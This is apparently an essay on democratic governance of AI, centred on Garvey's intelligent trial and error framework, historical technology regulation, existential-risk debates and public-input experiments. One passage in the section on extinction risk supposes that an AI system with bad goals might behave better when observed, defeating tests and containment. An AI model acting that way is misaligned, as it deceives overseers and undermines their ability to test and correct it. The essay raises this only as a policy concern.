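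Garvey's favourite example of a forgotten critic is Mortimer Taube, who directed research divisions at the Library of Congress and ran a successful data-processing business. In *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), Taube searched the AI literature for hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning. He found researchers citing one another until "thinking machines" seemed an established fact. Garvey says the book was widely influential, but Taube died in 1965 and histories of the field, mostly written by insiders, left him out. They usually mention two critics, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, whom AI researchers could dismiss as ignorant outsiders more easily than Taube or Bellman.

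Taube argued that AI needed critics from outside the field. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose bad work. Taube thought AI lacked this check because it dealt with logic and with machines its own researchers had built. He also thought its editors, reviewers and funders shared its assumptions and so could only correct details. Since the public was paying, he wanted critics of science who would judge the whole enterprise from outside, as art critics judge painting.

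Taube also compared AI to astrology and looked forward to the day when scientists would disown it. That view has held up poorly, because at least some claims about AI can now be checked in the way he found missing. A program either beats the chess champion or loses, and software can verify every line of a proof. But no such test exists for the claim that a system will be good for society, or that its risks are worth taking. Taube's argument still applies to those claims, which are the ones Garvey cares about.

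Garvey similarly complains that people forgot the public debate each time AI fell out of favour. The early debate was large. By a government count, more than 800 publications on the effects of automation and related technology appeared in the US between 1956 and 1963, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. Garvey contrasts this forgetting with nuclear power, where concern persisted and influenced how the industry developed.

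A less troubling explanation for the forgetting is that the thinking machines promised in 1958 didn't appear, which left little to argue about, whereas nuclear plants kept running and their neighbours kept worrying. By Garvey's own account, the pioneers' exaggerated promises also helped cause the alarm about jobs. If so, public deliberation in the 1960s started from the experts' hype rather than correcting it. The country lost the experience of having argued about such things, and people had to start again when the machines finally came.

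### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related argument from inside existential-risk research. They welcome the attention the subject now gets and don't think it is a distraction, but they object that a small group has built its own values into the definition of existential risk. They call this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: that humans should explore becoming something more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future usually matter most.

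The definition then gives odd results. In Bostrom's fuller account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would therefore belong in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Only some of those philosophers would want to maximize total well-being.

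They grant that an unpopular moral view might be correct, but argue that it is dangerous to let one group act on its own because nobody knows which view is correct. They describe the field as concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a disproportionate share of its money coming from the very rich. They also show how values get into policy. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century in *The Precipice*, yet he recommends research on building advanced AI safely over delaying or stopping it. That makes sense to someone who thinks humanity would lose a great deal without the technology, but someone who is content with the present world may see no reason to take the risk.

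Garvey's demand that the people at risk take part is weakest on extinction itself, as Cremer and Kemp more or less accept. Nearly everyone wants to avoid human extinction, whatever their view of cyborgs or space colonies, and the Quinnipiac figures suggest that fear of it is no longer niche. The demand is strongest on what else counts as losing humanity's potential and how much danger people would accept to gain the benefits of AI, because they disagree much more about those questions.

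Experts and the public can differ even over the same facts. A survey at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

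The two groups also weighed risk against benefit differently. Risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgments, and about a third as much in the experts'. If everyone rated a development at 2 points of benefit and 5 points of risk, the public's weights would make it slightly bad (2 − 5/2 = −0.5) and the experts' would make it slightly good (2 − 5/3 ≈ +0.3). Better information wouldn't remove that disagreement, because the two groups already agree on the ratings.

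Respondents in this analysis rated the danger to themselves. A professor of AI may have less to fear from automation than a claims clerk, and each could be right about their own position. Brauner and colleagues also asked about danger to society, but dropped those answers because they correlated so strongly with the personal ones. It is therefore unclear whether the experts thought AI was safer for everyone or were mostly thinking of people like themselves.

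## What does Garvey propose instead, and could it work?

Around 2017, Microsoft, Google, IBM and other technology companies began saying they wanted to "democratize" AI, by which they meant giving away code and programming tools. Garvey replied in 2018 that this looked much like earlier movements for free software and open access, and that its connection with democratic government was unclear. In the 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, he called the companies' approach economic democratization, meaning wider access to a product. He wants political democratization, meaning popular control over decisions about the technology.

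People can have access to AI without having control over how it is used. A claims clerk can download a free language model and still have no say in whether her insurance company replaces her with one. Wider access can even weaken popular control. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, so the public can't withdraw the model even if it votes to.

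Garvey thinks popular control would be wiser as well as fairer, because people with different interests catch mistakes that a single group would miss. If a company trained a model on people's data without their consent, Garvey would say that it made the decision without anyone to defend the public's privacy, rather than call it an ethical lapse. His description at least suggests a remedy, which is to include such people in the decision.

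### Five technologies and no catastrophe

Garvey's method, intelligent trial and error (ITE), grew out of his advisor's research. In *Averting Catastrophe*, first published in 1986, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite serious warnings. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They expected to find that regulators had done a poor job, but found them using five sensible strategies, though often incompletely: protect against the worst outcome, err on the side of caution, test for dangers in advance, learn from experience, and set priorities.

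Recombinant DNA is their strongest example. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment. Scientists then agreed to hold off on the most worrying experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded such research, banned six kinds of experiment and required containment for the rest. For the more dangerous work, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. They also tested some of the worst scenarios they could think of. The results were reassuring, and the NIH loosened its rules four times between 1978 and 1982.

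Nuclear power moved in the opposite direction. Early reactors were built far from towns or inside gas-tight buildings strong enough to hold whatever an accident released. But many of the reactors that utilities ordered in 1966 were six times as powerful as any then running, and engineers could no longer guarantee that the building would hold if the core melted. Regulators turned to preventing meltdowns, which meant trying to foresee every chain of failures that could cause one. The precautions were good enough at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a serious accident in 1979 gave people within fifty miles an average dose below 1% of a year's background radiation.

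Five cases are too few to establish much of a rule. If each technology independently had a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, the probability that all five would avoid one would still be 0.8^5, or about 33%. Morone and Woodhouse mention luck as a possible explanation and add that some cancers might not have appeared yet. They also looked only at the United States, which excludes the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India, that killed at least two thousand people. In *And Grappling With Its Risks*, a review of the book, Lowrance pointed to the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, both in 1986.

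Some of the five cases are doubtful successes. At the time, no country had done more about global warming than study it, and the planet has warmed a good deal since. A synopsis of Morone and Woodhouse's next book, carried by the bookseller Powell's, calls American nuclear power an "enormous failure", with huge financial losses and a virtual ban on new reactors. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* describes how people still disagree about whether the plants are safe.

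A larger problem with Garvey's use of the evidence is that the five historical cases support caution and learning much better than they support popular control. He told Stanford HAI that Woodhouse found the five strategies of intelligent trial and error (ITE) by asking how people had averted catastrophe. But the first two strategies on Garvey's list, public deliberation and democratic decision making, are not among the five in Morone and Woodhouse's 1986 book. Scientists mostly ran the recombinant DNA process themselves, and the government added representatives of public interest groups to the NIH's advisory committee only in 1978, when the controversy was already fading. The Atomic Energy Commission achieved its safety record with too little outside scrutiny. Morone and Woodhouse do credit activists with keeping regulators alert, and *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues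 in Science and Technology, draws on the history of nuclear weapons and biotechnology to argue that self-policing by experts is never enough.

### Twenty questions

Garvey's 2018 version has five strategies with four questions each. In shortened form, they are:

| Strategy | Questions |
|---|---|
| Public deliberation | 1. Did it start early? 2. Does it cover the widest feasible range of concerns? 3. Are participants well informed? 4. Is it deep and recurring? |
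| Democratic decision making | 5. Do all significant stakeholders have representatives? 6. Is the process transparent? 7. Do advocates or critics bear the burden of proof? 8. Do several groups share authority? |
| Prudence | 9. Are there strict initial precautions? 10. Do extra precautions cover worst cases and unknowns? 11. Does use of the technology grow gradually? 12. Can people easily recall, change or end it? |
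| Preparation for learning | 13. How strict is testing before release? 14. Do people with differing interests monitor the technology, with enough money? 15. What capacity exists to correct errors? 16. How strong are the incentives to do so? |
| Appropriate expertise | 17. What counteracts innovators' conflicts of interest? 18. Does anyone study how organisations could learn better? 19. Do disadvantaged groups get expert advice? 20. How many skilled communicators take part? |

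An evaluator gives each answer 1 to 5 points, adds them up and divides by 100 to get a percentage grade for democratization. A technology that scores 1 on every answer therefore still gets 20%, and one that scores 3 on every answer gets 60%. Subtracting 20 from the total and dividing by 80 would give a scale that runs from 0% to 100%.

Adding up the scores is a worse problem. A technology could get perfect scores on everything except prudence, where it gets four 1s because its developers took no initial precautions, ignored the worst case, rushed it to market and can't recall it. Its grade would still be (16 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 100, or 84%. Morone and Woodhouse put protection first because people can only learn from a mistake they survive, so excellent deliberation shouldn't make up for missing containment. Requiring a minimum score on prudence would fix this.

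### Grading American AI

The 2018 paper explains the scoring but does not score AI. The scores below are this reference's own. They cover deliberation and learning in the United States' development of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) and take three state laws into account.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026),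 it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. The scores are based on the assumption that all of these duties already apply.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early start | 2 | Legislators acted after chatbots were already in mass use |
| 2. Range of concerns | 3 | Public debate is broad, but these laws concentrate on severe safety risks |
| 3. Informed participants | 2 | Companies must disclose more, but the public still tends to underestimate AI |
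| 4. Depth and recurrence | 2 | Legislatures debate bills, but developers need not consult the public before training or releasing a model |
| 13. Testing before release | 2 | Developers largely choose their own tests and pass marks |
| 14. Monitoring | 3 | Incident reports, plus audits in Illinois |
| 15. Capacity to correct errors | 3 | A company can withdraw a model that it hosts, but not weights that it has published |
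| 16. Incentives to correct them | 2 | New York's maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue |

The scores come to 9 out of 20 for deliberation and 10 out of 20 for learning, or 47.5% overall. Without the one point that each question gets automatically, the total falls to 11 out of 32, about 34%. Garvey doesn't define what earns a 2 or a 4, and someone who scored every question one point lower or higher would get 27.5% or 67.5%. The total is therefore nearly useless, but the separate scores are more helpful. The laws mainly improve monitoring and incentives. Elected legislators passed them, which is a form of popular control, but the laws give the public more information about what developers do without giving it a regular part in the decisions.

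### Barriers and remedies

In a preliminary evaluation in 2018, Garvey found four barriers to democratizing AI. Deterministic stories reduced public debate to being for or against the technology. In the military and industry, executives and technical experts made decisions from the top down and out of public view. AI was developing so fast that companies had little reason to take strict precautions first, and other organisations had no time to respond to the effects. Finally, Garvey doubted that industry groups such as the Partnership on AI could deal with their members' conflicts of interest.

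In 2020 Garvey urged Stanford and similar institutions to fund AI research on poor people's problems, encourage the public to help decide what AI is needed and where, and educate people honestly about the risks. He also wanted them to advance AI for the public good even when that cut into private profits, and to devise policies that would slow innovation enough for social institutions to cope.

A university can do the first few of these things. It can also design a policy for slowing innovation, but only governments or the companies themselves can carry it out. Garvey doesn't explain in these texts how to win over legislators or companies that profit from speed. In 2018 he suggested that changing how people make decisions might do more good than codes of ethics or laws restricting particular technologies. But a company that likes making its decisions in private probably won't open them up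 unless a law requires it.

### Nobody learns from extinction

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for dangers of this kind, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it without ever having seen it happen.

Morone and Woodhouse agree with much of this. They think ordinary trial and error works well only when mistakes are bearable and people discover them fairly soon. Nuclear regulators never relied on it. When a technology doesn't meet those conditions, Morone and Woodhouse advise creating them, by first limiting the damage a mistake can do and then learning from the mistakes that occur. The feeble bacteria served this purpose. Garvey's questions about initial precautions, worst cases and gradual growth belong to the same approach, so Bostrom's objection defeats a policy of waiting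 for disaster but not ITE.

It is much less clear that anyone could create those conditions for a superintelligence. Biologists could contain and test recombinant DNA, and a bacterium doesn't change its behavior when watched. An AI system with bad goals might behave better under observation. Gradual growth helps only if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. The history of reactors is discouraging because engineers couldn't guarantee that containment they trusted at one size would work at the next. Morone and Woodhouse admit that they don't know much about what works when errors are catastrophic and feedback is missing. They suggest rehearsing with simulated emergencies, as pilots do.

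They also count prohibition among the ways to protect against a hazard, and the NIH banned six kinds of experiment until it knew more. The same rule would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence until somebody could show how to contain it. Many people who fear extinction already want something close to this. ITE is easier to apply to sentencing software, because a court can find the bias and stop using the program, although a person who has spent two extra years in prison can't get them back.

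### The ship in port

Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) also defends trial and error, but as a reason to regulate less. The blog post argues that laws forbidding experiments in advance deprive people of the growth and better lives those experiments might have brought. It borrows Thomas Aquinas's image of a captain who would keep his ship in port forever if his only goal were to preserve it.

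Garvey's call for slower innovation has this drawback, and he doesn't estimate how serious it would be. It can be minor, as it was with recombinant DNA, where the NIH began to relax its rules two years after issuing them. It can also be serious when no amount of evidence settles whether a technology is safe enough, as happened with American nuclear power. For AI, it could be minor or serious, depending largely on whether researchers find tests that people have reason to trust.

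Competition between countries is harder to deal with. The United States banned most fluorocarbon aerosol sprays to protect the ozone layer, but few other nations did the same. By the mid-1980s, worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals were as high as they had been at the peak of the controversy. Governments made real progress only after agreeing on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. Americans might likewise give up some of AI's benefits and remain exposed to most of the danger if they voted to slow it down and other countries did not.

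Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, reply that democratic procedures needn't be slow, and that a country that uses them to govern AI demonstrates the values it claims to defend. They also think such procedures could help it signal good intentions to rivals. The first point is reasonable, since a well-prepared citizens' panel can finish its work in weeks. But a government that fears losing a race will want proof that its rival has stopped, and good procedures at home don't provide that.

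### Asking the public

Ovadya and colleagues also have a clearer way than Garvey's to measure popular control. They define six levels according to how much power an organisation has handed over:

- Level 0: the organisation decides alone.
- Level 1: a public process informs its decision.
- Level 2: the public process produces a complete decision, which the organisation can change or veto only under rules set beforehand.
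- Level 3: the decision is binding.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, such as the planned release of a new model.
- Level 5: democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

They assess the quality of the process separately, including whether participants are representative and well informed, because a binding vote by a badly informed group could be worse than no vote. Garvey's single percentage combines these things.

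Experiments so far are mostly at the bottom of this scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. By Anthropic's account, the resulting list overlapped by about half with the company's own list. A research model trained on the public's list was less biased on a standard test and about as capable. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at level 1 because the company chose what to do with the results.

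It also involved little deliberation. People voted on one another's statements but didn't argue about them, so it would do badly on Garvey's fourth question. And they were choosing how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one. Meta has tried both representation and binding power, but not in the same body. Its Community Forums on AI are meant to represent the public but can only advise. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts but doesn't represent the public.

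The German survey by Brauner and colleagues suggests that people would be somewhat more cautious than experts if they had real power over AI, because they gave risk more weight relative to benefit. But people waiting for a cure may want AI to develop faster, and voters in a country that expects to win an AI race may choose to race.

An older case is encouraging. In 1976 Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory caused an uproar in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor warned of incurable diseases and monsters. The city council paused the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The residents had time to learn, a specific laboratory to consider and a council that could act on their advice. The trials at Anthropic and Meta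 gave participants no comparable influence over whether a company trains its next model.
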